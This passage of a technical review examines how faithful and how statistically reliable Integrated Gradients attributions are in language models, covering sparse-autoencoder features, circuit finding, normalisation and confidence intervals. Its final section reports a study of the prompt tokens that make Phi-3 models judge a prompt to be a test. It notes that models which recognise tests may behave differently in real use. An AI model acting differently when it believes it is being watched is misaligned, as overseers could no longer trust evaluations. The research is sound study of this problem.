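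Attribution is harder still when a model relies on the absence of a feature. In Zhou and colleagues' image tests, attribution methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, report a similar asymmetry for features inside a language model. IG can score only the tokens in a text, so it cannot score the absence of a word, even when the model relied on it.

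In practice, the person reading the explanation may also not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted signals in medical images and photographs of dogs, then tested IG and three other gradient methods. The methods could confirm that a model used a visible signal, such as a hospital tag, if the researcher already suspected it and examined images that contained it. They were less effective for a blurred background, and they could not reliably reveal an unknown signal from images without it. They also highlighted the signal in models that did not use it, an error that a test would miss if it included only models that use the signal.

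*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) found that several image methods that had done well in earlier tests sometimes failed when the model's known reasoning was more complicated. *AttributionLab* (2023) defends artificial settings as a controlled laboratory for examining a method before anyone relies on it, though it concedes that they may look primitive next to real data.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" in which developers first train a model that must use a known feature, then apply the explanation method they plan to use and check that it highlights that feature. For a classifier of long reviews, a realistic dry run would spread the planted evidence over many words and vary how strongly each word predicts the label.

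## Intervention tests on features learned inside a network

Researchers can change one part of an existing model's internal state and measure how the output responds, whereas planting a feature requires training a new model. Attribution scores for that internal state should predict the measured responses. IG suits these tests because its path can start in any layer whose values vary continuously.

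### Sparse autoencoders

To explain a hidden layer, one splits the network there. The lower part turns each token into a hidden state, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and $F$ becomes the function that the upper part computes from these states. A single number in a hidden state rarely has a clear meaning. Researchers therefore often translate the state with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few features. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use the decomposition

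$$h=\sum_i z_i v_i+b+\epsilon ,$$

where $v_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$, $z_i$ is its activation in this hidden state, $b$ is a constant vector and $\epsilon$ is the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training penalises activity, so most activations are zero. In the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, the error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance.

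IG gives each feature a single score, so there is no need to add up embedding dimensions.

An experimenter can check the score by switching the feature off, which is called ablation, or by increasing its activation, which is called steering. Unlike a removed word, a feature needs no replacement, because zero has a fixed meaning: the feature is inactive. Half of an activation is often a realistic value too, because features respond more strongly to some texts than to others. (In some autoencoders a feature activates only above a threshold, so very low values never occur.)

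But a state with every feature off may still be unsupported. It consists of $b$, plus $\epsilon$ if the experimenter keeps it, and probably no text produces it. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) passes on a related warning that setting internal components to zero can break a model even when those components are unimportant.

### Explaining a probe and testing the language model

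Xie and Al-Moubayed measured how well IG, SHAP and simpler scores predict the effects of ablation and steering. They used GPT-2 Small, film reviews from SST2 and an autoencoder with 32,768 features for the model's layer 7.

The attribution scores explain the output of a probe rather than GPT-2's own output. The probe is a separate classifier that predicts a review's sentiment from the feature activations at the review's last token. A linear probe was 76% accurate. A multilayer probe with one hidden layer of 32 units reached 74% using only 116 frequently active features. The attribution baseline was the average activation in 100 training texts.

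For a linear probe with the output $\sum_j w_jz_j+c$, the slope for feature $j$ is $w_j$ at every point on the path. With a baseline activation of $z'_j$, the score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_j=(z_j-z'_j)\int_0^1 w_j\,d\alpha=(z_j-z'_j)\,w_j ,$$

which is the gradient times the displacement. SHAP gives the same number here, so a linear probe can reveal a programming error but cannot show which method is better. In the multilayer probe the slopes change along the path, and the methods can differ. The rank correlation between IG and gradient times displacement was 0.80.

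To measure the true effects, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited one feature at a time in GPT-2 and recorded how much the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful" changed. The table gives rank correlations between the scores and these changes, ignoring signs under "strength" and including them under "direction". The steering columns cover all 116 features, edited at the last token, and the ablation columns cover 20 randomly chosen features, edited at every token.

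| Probe | Score | Steering, strength | Steering, direction | Ablation, strength | Ablation, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | IG, SHAP, gradient × displacement | 0.256 | −0.054 | −0.045 | −0.164 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410 | −0.183 | 0.448 |
| Multilayer | IG | 0.278 | −0.046 | 0.114 | −0.290 |
| Multilayer | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 | 0.194 | −0.140 |
| Multilayer | Gradient × displacement | 0.197 | −0.031 | −0.068 | −0.197 |
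| Multilayer | Size of first-layer weights | −0.011 | – | −0.403 | – |

After correction for the number of tests, the only significant steering results are the correlations of 0.256, 0.278 and 0.279 for strength and the probe weight's correlation of 0.410 for direction. The ablation results are too uncertain to rank the methods, because with 20 features a correlation must reach about 0.45 to be significant even without correction.

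The low correlations may not be caused by IG. For the linear probe, a feature's IG score on one text is exactly the change in the probe's output when the feature moves from the baseline to its actual activation. The scores are therefore correct for the probe, but the test concerns GPT-2, which may not use the same information when it predicts "wonderful" or "awful".

Averaging can explain why the scores fail to predict direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed scores over 2,000 texts, which for the linear probe gives $w_j(\bar z_j-z'_j)$. Both $\bar z_j$ and $z'_j$ are average activations in random samples from the same dataset, so their difference is mostly sampling error and its sign is close to random. The probe weight $w_j$ doesn't include this difference, and it predicts direction best.

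In the multilayer probe, IG correlates at 0.62 with SHAP but at only 0.28 with the strength of steering effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods is not evidence of faithfulness. The methods explain the same probe relative to the same average activations, so they can agree whether or not GPT-2 relies on the features they rank highly.

### Scores for single texts

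The study also used ablation on 100 sentences to compare averaged scores with scores for individual texts. It tested only SHAP, but the linear-probe results also apply to IG because the two methods give identical scores for a linear probe. For each sentence, the candidates were the top 20 features by either kind of score.

Across all candidate features, the linear probe's scores for individual sentences correlated at 0.41 with effect strength, compared with −0.27 for averaged scores. Much of this advantage came from inactive features, because switching them off has no effect and a score for one sentence reflects which features are active in it. Among active features, the correlations were 0.20 for individual scores and 0.29 for averaged ones. With the multilayer probe, averaged scores were clearly better, at 0.37 compared with 0.08 for individual scores.

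Individual scores still predicted the direction of effects better than averaged scores did. Among active features, individual scores correlated with the signed effects at 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the multilayer probe, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for averaged scores. The gaps are large mainly because the averaged scores correlate negatively with the effects, and the individual scores are barely better than chance. All 100 sentences share one set of averaged scores, so an unlucky pattern of signs in that set would affect every sentence. Repeating the test with other background samples would show whether the negative correlations persist.

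### Adding and removing a sentiment word

Xie and Al-Moubayed then edited the text of the reviews. They either deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence or appended a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral one. They labelled the features whose activation changed and tested whether high scores identified them. They measured success by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

SHAP scores reached 0.79 after an addition but only 0.52 after a deletion, although GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletion pairs. Individual scores also correlated more strongly with the effects of ablating individual features after additions (0.54) than after deletions (0.25).

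The proposed explanation is that deleting a word changes many features slightly, so no single one stands out. Position could also matter, because an added clause always comes at the end of the text, next to the token whose features the probe reads, while a deleted word can be anywhere. Adding and deleting the same word at the same position would separate the effect of its position from the effect of its absence.

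### Connections between features

Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) use IG in *SCALAR* to score connections between features in different layers. Their main model is a 216,000-parameter transformer trained on Shakespeare. They treat each later feature's activation as the output and the activations in an earlier layer as the input. IG then divides the later activation among the earlier features.

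The path starts with all earlier features at zero, and a sum of five terms approximates the integral. If $a_{ij}^{(s)}$ is the score of earlier feature $i$ for later feature $j$ in sample $s$, the overall score of the connection is the root mean square over 576 samples:

$$S_{ij}=\sqrt{\frac1{576}\sum_{s=1}^{576}\big(a_{ij}^{(s)}\big)^2}.$$

Squaring prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling, but it also discards the direction of the effect.

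Completeness can fail here even with many steps. These autoencoders keep a fixed number of the most active features and set the rest to zero, so a later feature's activation jumps when it enters the selected group. Suppose the activation stays at 0 until $\alpha=0.6$, jumps to 0.6 and then rises steadily to 1. The gradients account only for the final rise of 0.4, so the scores miss more than half of the change. The published formula sets the sum of the scores equal to the later feature's activation, which is correct only if that activation is zero at the baseline.

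Fillingham and colleagues repeated the scoring with a second random sample and obtained "virtually identical" scores, though they give no figure. This suggests that 576 samples are enough to average out differences between samples. But an error from the baseline, the five-term sum or the jumps would be the same in both runs, so the agreement does not show that the scores are faithful.

Even an intervention can give a repeatable wrong answer. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes steering code that pushed a feature in the wrong direction, where a ReLU cut off the response, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0. The fix was to record the feature's sign. The paper also compares an ablation's effect on its target with its average effect on all other features. A ratio near 1 means the ablation is no more specific than general damage.

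SCALAR includes an intervention that keeps the highest-scoring connections, cuts the others and measures how much the model's predictions change. But the benchmark compares autoencoder designs using the same scoring method for all of them, so its results don't show whether IG ranks the connections better than a single gradient would.

### Baselines inside BERT layers

A BERT layer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward step that processes each token separately. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) applies IG to these steps with several baselines to estimate how much each token entering a layer contributes to each token leaving it.

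They calculate the answer in two ways. One applies IG to the whole layer. The other applies it separately to attention and to the rest of the layer, then combines the results. Let $A_{ijh}$ be token $i$'s share of the output of attention head $h$ at token $j$, and $M_{hj}$ that head's share of the layer's output at token $j$. The combined share is

$$C_{ij}=\sum_h A_{ijh}M_{hj}.$$

IG needs a single number as its output, and the distance between the output vector and its value at the baseline serves as that number. The table gives the average difference between the whole-layer and combined shares on 1,700 sentences, with smaller values meaning closer agreement. "Target token" means every token starts as a copy of token $j$. Token $j$ therefore does not change and scores zero, so some versions fill in an estimate of its share.

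| Whole-layer baseline | Attention baseline | Zero baseline after attention | Baseline taken from attention's starting output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Target token, own share filled in | 0.769 | 0.770 |
| Zero | Zero | 0.777 | – |
| Target token | Target token | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| Target token | Target token, own share filled in | 0.239 | – |
| Target token, own share filled in | Target token, own share filled in | 0.784 | 0.784 |
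| Target token, own share filled in | Zero | 0.791 | – |

The paper reports only the three best combinations for each whole-layer baseline. According to the paper, values are not comparable between those baselines. Within each group of three, changing the baseline after attention makes almost no difference, and changing the attention baseline matters slightly more.

Part of the close agreement at 0.214 is automatic, because both calculations give the target token a share of zero. The residual connection may explain some of the disagreement elsewhere, because the combined calculation keeps fixed the copy of each token's vector that bypasses attention, while the whole-layer calculation from a zero baseline changes it. More importantly, Suzuki and colleagues compare one set of IG scores with another and never change a token's vector to measure the effect. Close agreement makes the scores easier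 to combine, but both sets could be wrong about the layer in the same way.

### IG in circuit finding

Researchers had already tested IG against interventions in 2024, when they used it to find circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that performs a task almost as well as the whole network. The direct way to find one is activation patching, which replaces one internal value with the value it takes on an altered text and measures the change in output. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections between its components, so testing each one is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the changes at once by multiplying each difference in value by a gradient.

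Marks and colleagues used gradients at ten points between the two values. They report that a single gradient estimated the measured effects accurately for most features but underestimated them in the earliest parts of the network, where IG was significantly more accurate.

They then tested whole circuits on subject–verb agreement by setting everything outside the circuit to its average value. Fewer than 100 features and error terms reproduced most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 individual neurons to reproduce half of it. They left the earliest layers out of this test because those layers respond to specific words. They used IG to select the parts of both kinds of circuit, so the difference is better evidence for using features than for using IG.

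In a second experiment, Marks and colleagues used a classifier that had learned to predict people's professions from data in which gender matched profession perfectly. They used IG to find influential features, and a person chose which ones to switch off as irrelevant to the task. Switching these off raised accuracy for profession on balanced data from 61.9% to 88.5% and lowered the classifier's agreement with gender from 87.4% to 54.0%. The features found with IG therefore included some that the classifier relied on, although a person had to select them.

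Hanna and colleagues instead moved the input embeddings from an altered text to the original and averaged the gradients at five points along the way. For example, they compared "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet", which should be followed by different verbs. They selected connections by their scores to form a circuit, and replaced all others with their values for the altered text. Across six tasks on GPT-2 Small, circuits found with IG reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as those found with a single gradient. Circuits found with activation patching sometimes did better than either.

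This is useful evidence about unsupported points, because the gradients there still helped to find connections the model uses. However, the setting is favourable because both ends of the path are real texts, often differing in a single word, so most embeddings stay the same. The path from a sentence to a row of zeros or masks is much longer. The method is still used, for example in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), which applies it to knowledge editing and cites saturation as the reason for preferring it to a single gradient.

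### Gradients of the model's own output

Guo, Li and Chen reported a more recent intervention test in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (October 2026). They compared probes with gradients of the language model's own output, but did not test IG. They used autoencoders for GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic.

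If $H$ is the hidden state and $\Delta(H)$ the edit, their gradient score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top\nabla F(H)\big].$$

For an ablation, the gradient-based prediction is the average of activation times gradient, with the sign reversed because the edit removes the feature. It correctly predicted whether an ablation would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases with a nonzero effect, compared with 17% to 35% for probes. These figures count a prediction of zero as wrong, and the probes often predicted zero because they read only the last token, where many of the features were never active.

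A feature's statistical association with an answer can be a misleading guide to its effect on that answer. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature most strongly associated with the answer barely changed this probability, while switching off the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403. The gradient closely predicted both results.

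These findings suggest that the weak correlations in Xie and Al-Moubayed's study may have come more from error in their probe than from the attribution method. The scores also passed through this probe, which read only the last token. Applying IG to GPT-2's own logit difference on the same features would test this explanation.

A single gradient also becomes less accurate as the change grows. In Guo and colleagues' steering tests, it was almost exact for small changes and still had the right sign in nearly all cases when the change equaled a feature's maximum activation. At five times that size, the measured effect per unit of change differed from the gradient by more than half in most cases. Averaging the gradient along the edit would remove this error, but running the edited model once gives the same number, as it does for other estimators that score one feature at a time. IG saves computation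 only when it scores many features together along one path, and those scores can differ from the effects of ablating each feature separately.

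## Statistics across samples: normalising, averaging and uncertainty

IG gives a score to every embedding dimension of every token in a text. To claim that a model relies on the word "not", a user has to combine each token's dimension scores into one, put the scores from different texts on a common scale and average them. Each step can change which words rank highest, even when every integral is exact. The average also has a margin of error, which depends on more than the number of texts.

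### Combining the dimensions of an embedding

If a token's dimension scores are $s_1,\dots,s_D$, the usual ways to combine them are

$$\text{signed sum}=\sum_d s_d,\qquad \text{absolute sum}=\sum_d |s_d|,\qquad \text{norm}=\sqrt{\sum_d s_d^2}.$$

The norm is the length of the score vector. Suppose a text has two tokens, each with two dimensions.

| Token | Scores by dimension | Signed sum | Absolute sum | Norm |
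|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 and −2.9 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 4.17 |
| B | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 |

The signed sum ranks B first, while the absolute sum and the norm rank A first. Only the signed sum shows whether a token raised or lowered the output. It is also the only one that preserves completeness, because the signed sums add up to the output difference of 1, while the absolute sums total 6.8 and the norms 4.8.

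Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, use the signed sum to find words that make a language model judge a prompt to be a test. *Jacobian Scopes* uses the norm. Its version of Input × Gradient is

$$\big\lVert x_t\odot\nabla_{x_t} z\big\rVert_2 ,$$

where $z$ is the logit of the correct token and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

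The sum of absolute IG scores can be far larger than the change in output, because positive and negative scores no longer cancel. In *Attribution Through the Decoder*, Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026) summed absolute scores over the pixels of each of 50 plant photographs, from which a network estimated the time of day. The median ratio of this sum to the change in output was 23 for one output and −45 for another, negative because that output typically fell. Absolute sums over embedding dimensions ignore cancellation in the same way.

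How much a token's dimension scores cancel may also depend on the arbitrary coordinates in which the network stores its embeddings. The earlier rotation example showed that an equivalent network can give these scores a different norm but the same signed sum. Their absolute sum can change too. For a model with output $e_1-e_2$, a word at (1, 1) and a zero baseline, the dimension scores are 1 and −1. In an equivalent network with the embeddings rotated by 45 degrees, both scores are zero, so the absolute sum falls from 2 to 0.

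The length of the plain gradient does not change under a rotation, but it measures sensitivity to small movements, not a share of the output difference. A user who wants the strength of a contribution regardless of its sign can sum the attributions across dimensions and then take the absolute value.

Signed sums are useful for models that split words into fragments, because adding the fragments' scores gives a score for the whole word without changing the total for the text. For example, if "un", "believ" and "able" have scores of 0.5, 1.0 and −0.2, the whole word has a score of 1.3.

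### Normalising scores within a text

Users often rescale scores before comparing texts. The table shows how three common divisors change scores of 2.00 and −1.95, which add up to an output difference of 0.05.

| Divisor | First score | Second score | What the result measures in each text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | −1.95 | Contribution in units of the output, such as logits |
| Output difference | 40 | −39 | Share of the net change |
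| Sum of absolute scores | 0.51 | −0.49 | Share of all contributions, for and against |
| Largest absolute score | 1.00 | −0.98 | Strength relative to the top token in that text |

Unscaled scores allow the most direct comparison between texts. If a word scores 2 in one text and 1 in another, it contributed twice as much to the logit in the first, provided both explanations use the same output and the same kind of baseline.

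Dividing by the output difference is useful when all the texts have large net changes. When positive and negative evidence nearly cancel, as here, the shares become very large and very sensitive to integration error. If using too few steps lowers the first score from 2.00 to 1.94, the scores add up to −0.01, and dividing by that total gives shares of −194 and 195. Dividing by the measured output difference of 0.05 instead gives 38.8 and −39, which is more stable, but these shares no longer add up to 1.

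Dividing by a negative output difference also reverses the sign of a word's score. If the output falls by 4 and a word scores −2, its share is 0.5. The positive share means that the word contributed in the same direction as the overall change, so averaging shares over texts with rising and falling outputs doesn't show whether the word raises the output.

The sum of absolute scores is close to zero only if every score is, and dividing by it preserves the signs. Users can then compare a word's share of the evidence across texts, but they lose the size of the effect. A text with scores of 0.0200 and −0.0195 gets the same normalised values, 0.51 and −0.49, as one with scores of 2.00 and −1.95, although its words changed the output by a hundredth as much.

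Dividing each token's score by the largest absolute score in its text shows only how that token compares with the top token in the same text. The top token always gets 1 or −1, so these values don't show whether it mattered more in one text than in another. A single extreme score also makes all the other tokens in its text look weak.

Dividing a text's token scores by any of these divisors preserves their order by absolute size, and dividing by a positive one also preserves their signed order. Removal tests that use only the order therefore give the same result with or without the division, though the results of the soft tests that Huang and Chan corrected can change.

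### Averaging over texts

If a word scores +3 in one text and −3 in another, its mean score is 0 and its mean absolute score is 3. The mean score shows whether the word raises the output on average, and the mean absolute score shows how strongly it contributes. A word that has no effect on the output scores 0 on both, so reporting both distinguishes it from a word whose positive and negative scores cancel out.

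In *Vision-based Deep Learning Analysis of Unordered Biomedical Tabular Datasets*, Mostafa, Massoud and colleagues (2026) average absolute IG scores over the patients in each class to find genes associated with different cancers. The inputs are measured gene activities, not learned embeddings, so there are no embedding dimensions to combine. For breast tumours, they subtract the average for non-aggressive tumours from the average for aggressive ones and interpret a positive difference as a greater contribution to the "aggressive" prediction.

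That reading depends on the signs of the scores, which are lost when absolute values are averaged. Because IG is calculated for the logit of the predicted class, a negative score counts against that class. If a gene scores −3 in every aggressive tumour and −1 in every non-aggressive one, the difference in mean absolute scores is +2, even though every score is negative. Reporting a signed average alongside the absolute one would reveal this.

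Noise can also inflate a token's mean absolute score, and more data does not remove this bias. If a token's true score is always 0 but numerical noise adds zero-mean, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, its mean absolute score approaches about 0.8, while its signed mean approaches 0. Ranking by mean absolute score can therefore place this token above one that consistently scores 0.5.

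Signed averages are fragile when the baseline is itself an average of the data, as it was for Xie and Al-Moubayed's sparse-autoencoder features.

### Text length and word frequency

Completeness makes token scores depend on text length. If a 10-token review and a 400-token review both raise the output by 4 logits, the average token score is 0.4 in the short review and 0.01 in the long one. A word that occurs mainly in short reviews can then have a higher average score than an equally influential word that occurs mainly in long ones.

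Shares of the absolute total also depend on text length. A 10% share is average in a text of 10 tokens but 20 times the average in a text of 200. Multiplying each share by the number of tokens corrects for this and makes the average value 1. Comparing texts of similar length is safer still, because a model may also process long and short texts differently.

Mostafa and colleagues report that attribution concentrates on fewer genes when they reduce the input from 4,000 genes to 622. If the scores are shares of a total, the average share rises from 0.025% to 0.16% simply because there are fewer genes. Comparing each gene's share with the average for its input size would show how much of the concentration remains after accounting for this.

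Ranking words by total score favours common words, while ranking by mean score favours rare ones, whose means are the least certain. Suppose that in 10,000 reviews "not" occurs 1,000 times with a mean score of 0.2, and "dreadful" occurs five times with a mean of 3. "Not" has the larger total, 200 compared with 15, so it contributes more to the model's predictions over the whole collection, but "dreadful" has the stronger effect when it appears.

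Words repeated within a text also need care. If one review contains "boring" ten times and ten others contain it once each, averaging over occurrences gives the first review half the weight. Averaging within each review first gives all eleven reviews equal weight.

### Four sources of uncertainty

A final average of, say, 0.30 could change if the user took more integration steps, drew different baselines, chose different texts or retrained the model with another seed.

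| Source | How to measure it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Finite steps | Repeat with more steps and check the completeness gap | More steps, or better placement |
| Sampled baselines | Compare scores from different baselines | More baselines |
| Sampled inputs | Compare scores from different texts | More texts |
| Training seeds | Compare scores from retrained models | More training runs |

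Using a finite number of steps causes a systematic error in IG. With a fixed baseline and a fixed grid of steps, IG returns the same scores each time, apart from rounding, so every run can have the same error. Repeating the calculation is informative only for methods with a random component. Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, studied that kind of variation in LIME, KernelSHAP and two related methods, running LIME up to 1,000 times on a single patient's record. They excluded uncertainty about the classifier. The correlation between a feature's score and its variation from run to run averaged only 0.13 in one dataset and 0.01 in the other, so a high score did not indicate a stable one.

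Averaging over more texts reduces sampling error, but it does not remove differences caused by the choice of baseline. Even when thousands of texts make each average very precise, mask-token and padding-token baselines can give different results about which words matter.

### Error bars for sampled baselines

In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) derived a simple confidence interval for explanations that average over many reference inputs. They worked with Shapley values, for which the scores for a distribution of references equal the mean of the scores for the individual references, so ordinary statistics for a mean apply.

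IG averaged over sampled baselines, as in expected gradients, has the same structure. For one text and one trained model:

1. Draw $N$ baselines independently from the chosen distribution.
2. Run IG from each baseline and add up the dimensions to get $N$ scores for token $t$.
3. Calculate their mean $\bar A_t$ and standard deviation $s_t$.
4. Report the 95% interval

$$\bar A_t\pm 1.96\,\frac{s_t}{\sqrt N}.$$

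Each token's attributions have to be summed over dimensions before the standard deviation is computed, because errors in different dimensions can cancel or reinforce each other.

In the earlier toy example with four possible baselines, the first feature's scores have a mean of 1.125 and a standard deviation of 2.09. With 100 sampled baselines the standard error is about 0.21, so the interval extends 0.41 on either side of the estimate.

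To test whether one feature outranks another, the user should subtract their scores for each baseline and calculate the interval for the mean difference. In the same example, the second feature exceeds the first by 1.5 on average. With 100 baselines, the standard error of this difference is 0.40. Treating the two scores as independent gives 0.35, which is too low because a baseline that lowers one feature's score tends to raise the other's.

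Merrick and Taly applied their interval to a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. For one prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of the day had a mean score of −10 across 100 references, with an interval from −36 to 15, so the sign of the score was uncertain. The full test set gave an interval from 0.0 to 5.1.

Even with the narrower interval, the mean can be a poor summary. The hour's score averaged only 3 over all references, compared with 47 for temperature, yet the hour had the largest absolute score in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. Its score was strongly positive relative to some hours and strongly negative relative to others. Merrick and Taly recommend checking the spread before relying on a mean, and they group references that give similar explanations so that each group can be averaged separately.

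Their method also covers some random approximations within each run, if these are correct on average and independent of the choice of reference. The interval is therefore also valid for expected gradients with one gradient per baseline, taken at a random position, and includes the uncertainty from both the baseline and the position. But with a fixed grid of steps, every run can have an error in the same direction, which the interval does not include.

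### When a bootstrap over inputs is valid

A bootstrap estimates how much a result would change with a different sample of texts. The user draws $n$ texts at random, with replacement, from a collection of $n$, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, and then recalculates the result. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. The user needs to calculate the scores for each text only once.

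The interval is valid under these conditions:

- The question concerns this trained model, with this baseline and number of steps.
- The texts are a representative and reasonably large sample of the texts of interest.
- Each unit that the user resamples is independent of the others.
- Each repetition includes every later step, such as normalising the scores and discarding rare words.

Independence is the condition that token data most easily violate. Ten occurrences of a word in one review are not ten independent observations, so the user should resample reviews, not tokens. If a word occurs ten times in each of 30 reviews, and its scores within a review have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 occurrences provide about as much information as 55 independent ones. For the Parkinson's data of Niwarthana and colleagues, the right unit to resample would be the person, not the brain scan.

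Bin Zaqy and Bent deleted up to 100 pixels per image to check the direction of each score. Because deletions within an image are not independent, they used the number of images as the approximate sample size. With that sample size, some success rates of 52% to 53% were indistinguishable from chance.

A comparison of two methods should pair their results on each text. *Jacobian Scopes* reports AOPC values for Fisher Scope and Input × Gradient on story excerpts with LLaMA-3.2 1B, each with a standard error of 0.01. If these errors are treated as independent, the interval for the difference extends roughly 0.03 on either side. The paper's comparison within passages reduces this to 0.012, because it removes the variation that comes from some passages being harder than others for both methods.

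The standard errors in *Jacobian Scopes* measure only the variation across 1,000 passages. They do not include error from using 20 integration steps or variation from retraining the models.

A bootstrap is less reliable for determining which word ranks first, since a tiny change in scores can move a different word to the top. Reporting how often each word stays in the top ten across the repetitions is more informative.

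### Training seeds

A researcher who claims that models trained on certain data rely on a certain word needs to test models trained with more than one seed, because another training run could produce a model that relies on something else. A bank that only wants to explain the decisions of the model it uses doesn't need other seeds.

An invented example shows how much seeds can matter. Let the score of a word in text $i$, from a model with seed $s$, be

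$$Y_{si}=\mu+a_s+b_i .$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all possible seeds and texts, $a_s$ the effect of the seed and $b_i$ the effect of the text. The effects are additive and independent, with standard deviations of 0.2 for seeds and 1 for texts. A researcher trains three models and applies each to the same 10,000 texts. The standard error of the overall mean is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2^2}{3}+\frac{1^2}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.116 .$$

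Ignoring the seeds gives a standard error of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$, which is almost twelve times too small. Treating all 30,000 scores as independent gives an even smaller value, 0.006. The seeds contribute most of the uncertainty, although their standard deviation is only a fifth of that for texts, because there are only three seeds and 10,000 texts.

Using a million texts would lower the standard error only to 0.115, while using ten seeds with the original 10,000 texts would lower it to 0.064. With only three seeds, the researcher's estimate of the standard deviation across seeds would also be very imprecise. A 95% interval would therefore use a multiplier of about 4.3 instead of 1.96 and extend about 0.5 on either side of the mean, compared with 0.02 from a bootstrap over texts.

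In real networks, a new seed may raise a word's score in some texts and lower it in others. This adds a third term to the formula, and that term shrinks as the number of seeds or texts grows. With only one training run, we can't estimate the seed effect, so the interval applies only to that model.

Bin Zaqy and Bent measured a similar imbalance in networks that estimate where a person is looking. They compared two versions of Grad-CAM, which produces heatmaps from an image network's internal layers, by deleting the highest-scoring 10% of pixels and recording how far the predicted direction moved. The difference between the versions averaged 1.97 degrees over five seeds and 2,996 images. The interval based on seeds was ±0.58 degrees, about six times as wide as the ±0.10 degrees from a bootstrap over images.

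At 80% deletion, the choice of interval changes the conclusion. The difference was −0.48 degrees, and the bootstrap interval of −0.53 to −0.42 suggests that the ranking of the two versions had clearly reversed, but the test over seeds found no significant difference ($p=0.32$). The reversal held on average for these five networks but may not hold for others.

The study measured deletion results for Grad-CAM. It did not test embeddings or measure how IG scores vary, so the sixfold ratio cannot be used to estimate the ratio in a language model. But the same arithmetic applies to any average over a few training runs and many inputs.

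### Which words make Phi-3 judge a prompt to be a test

Models that recognise a test may behave differently from how they behave in real use, which would make the test misleading. Singh and Chaudhary used IG to look for the words that trigger this recognition in Phi-3 Mini and Phi-3 Medium, two small language models from Microsoft. Their procedure was:

1. Generate 300 prompts with another language model, some written like test questions and others like requests from real users.
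2. Place each prompt inside an instruction to answer only "Evaluation" or "Deployment".
3. Take the difference between the logits of these two answers as the output.
4. Run IG with 50 steps from a baseline of zero embeddings, and set the gradients for the surrounding instruction to zero.
5. Add up the dimensions with their signs, combine the scores of each token over all prompts, and discard tokens that occur fewer than three times.

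Tokens with high positive scores are "promoters" of the answer "Evaluation", and those with negative scores are "inhibitors". In Phi-3 Mini, the top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total signal, compared with about 45% in Phi-3 Medium. Singh and Chaudhary conclude that the smaller model reacts to a few formatting cues, such as multiple-choice brackets, while the larger one uses the wider context.

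The signed sum suits the question because the direction of each word's effect matters. The percentages are harder to interpret because they depend on what counts as the total signal. For example, with scores of 5, 1 and −4, the top token has 50% of the absolute total but 250% of the net total.

The text and tables report no interval for any of the four sources of uncertainty. The fixed zero baseline adds no sampling error, although a different baseline could give a different list of words. The finite number of steps is a more serious concern. Phi-3 Mini and Medium use RMSNorm, so a 50-step sum can miss much of the change near a zero baseline. Singh and Chaudhary give no completeness gap, and a larger gap in one model could by itself make the two models differ in concentration.

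Setting the instruction's gradients to zero removes its scores, but its words still vary along the path. Holding the instruction at its actual value throughout could change the prompt's scores, as with the timing of diagnoses in health records. This would compare the full input with a baseline that has the intact instruction and an empty prompt, which is closer to the intended question. The prompt scores would then add up to a measurable difference in output, making the completeness gap easy to check.

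The threshold of three occurrences does little to stop tokens from ranking highly by chance. Suppose 1,000 irrelevant tokens each occur three times, and their attributions have a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The largest of their averages will typically be about 1.9. If each token occurred 300 times, the largest average would be about 0.19. Ranking by averages would therefore fill the list with rare tokens. Ranking by totals would instead favour tokens that recur in many prompts, such as the brackets in multiple-choice questions.

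A bootstrap could estimate this uncertainty for each Phi-3 model. The published examples come in pairs, with one test version and one realistic version of a similar task, so the bootstrap should resample whole pairs and repeat the filtering and ranking on each draw. The resulting interval would apply only to prompts of this kind. Singh and Chaudhary designed the prompts around artificial details and formatting, so it is unsurprising that formatting cues are among the top tokens.

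The study applies IG to only one trained model of each size, so it cannot separate the effect of size from other differences between the two models, such as their random seeds. An analysis of the written reasoning of six models from three families gives some support for an effect of size. Artificial details and formatting accounted for at least 90% of the reasons in the three smallest models and about 60% to 70% in the other three. Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

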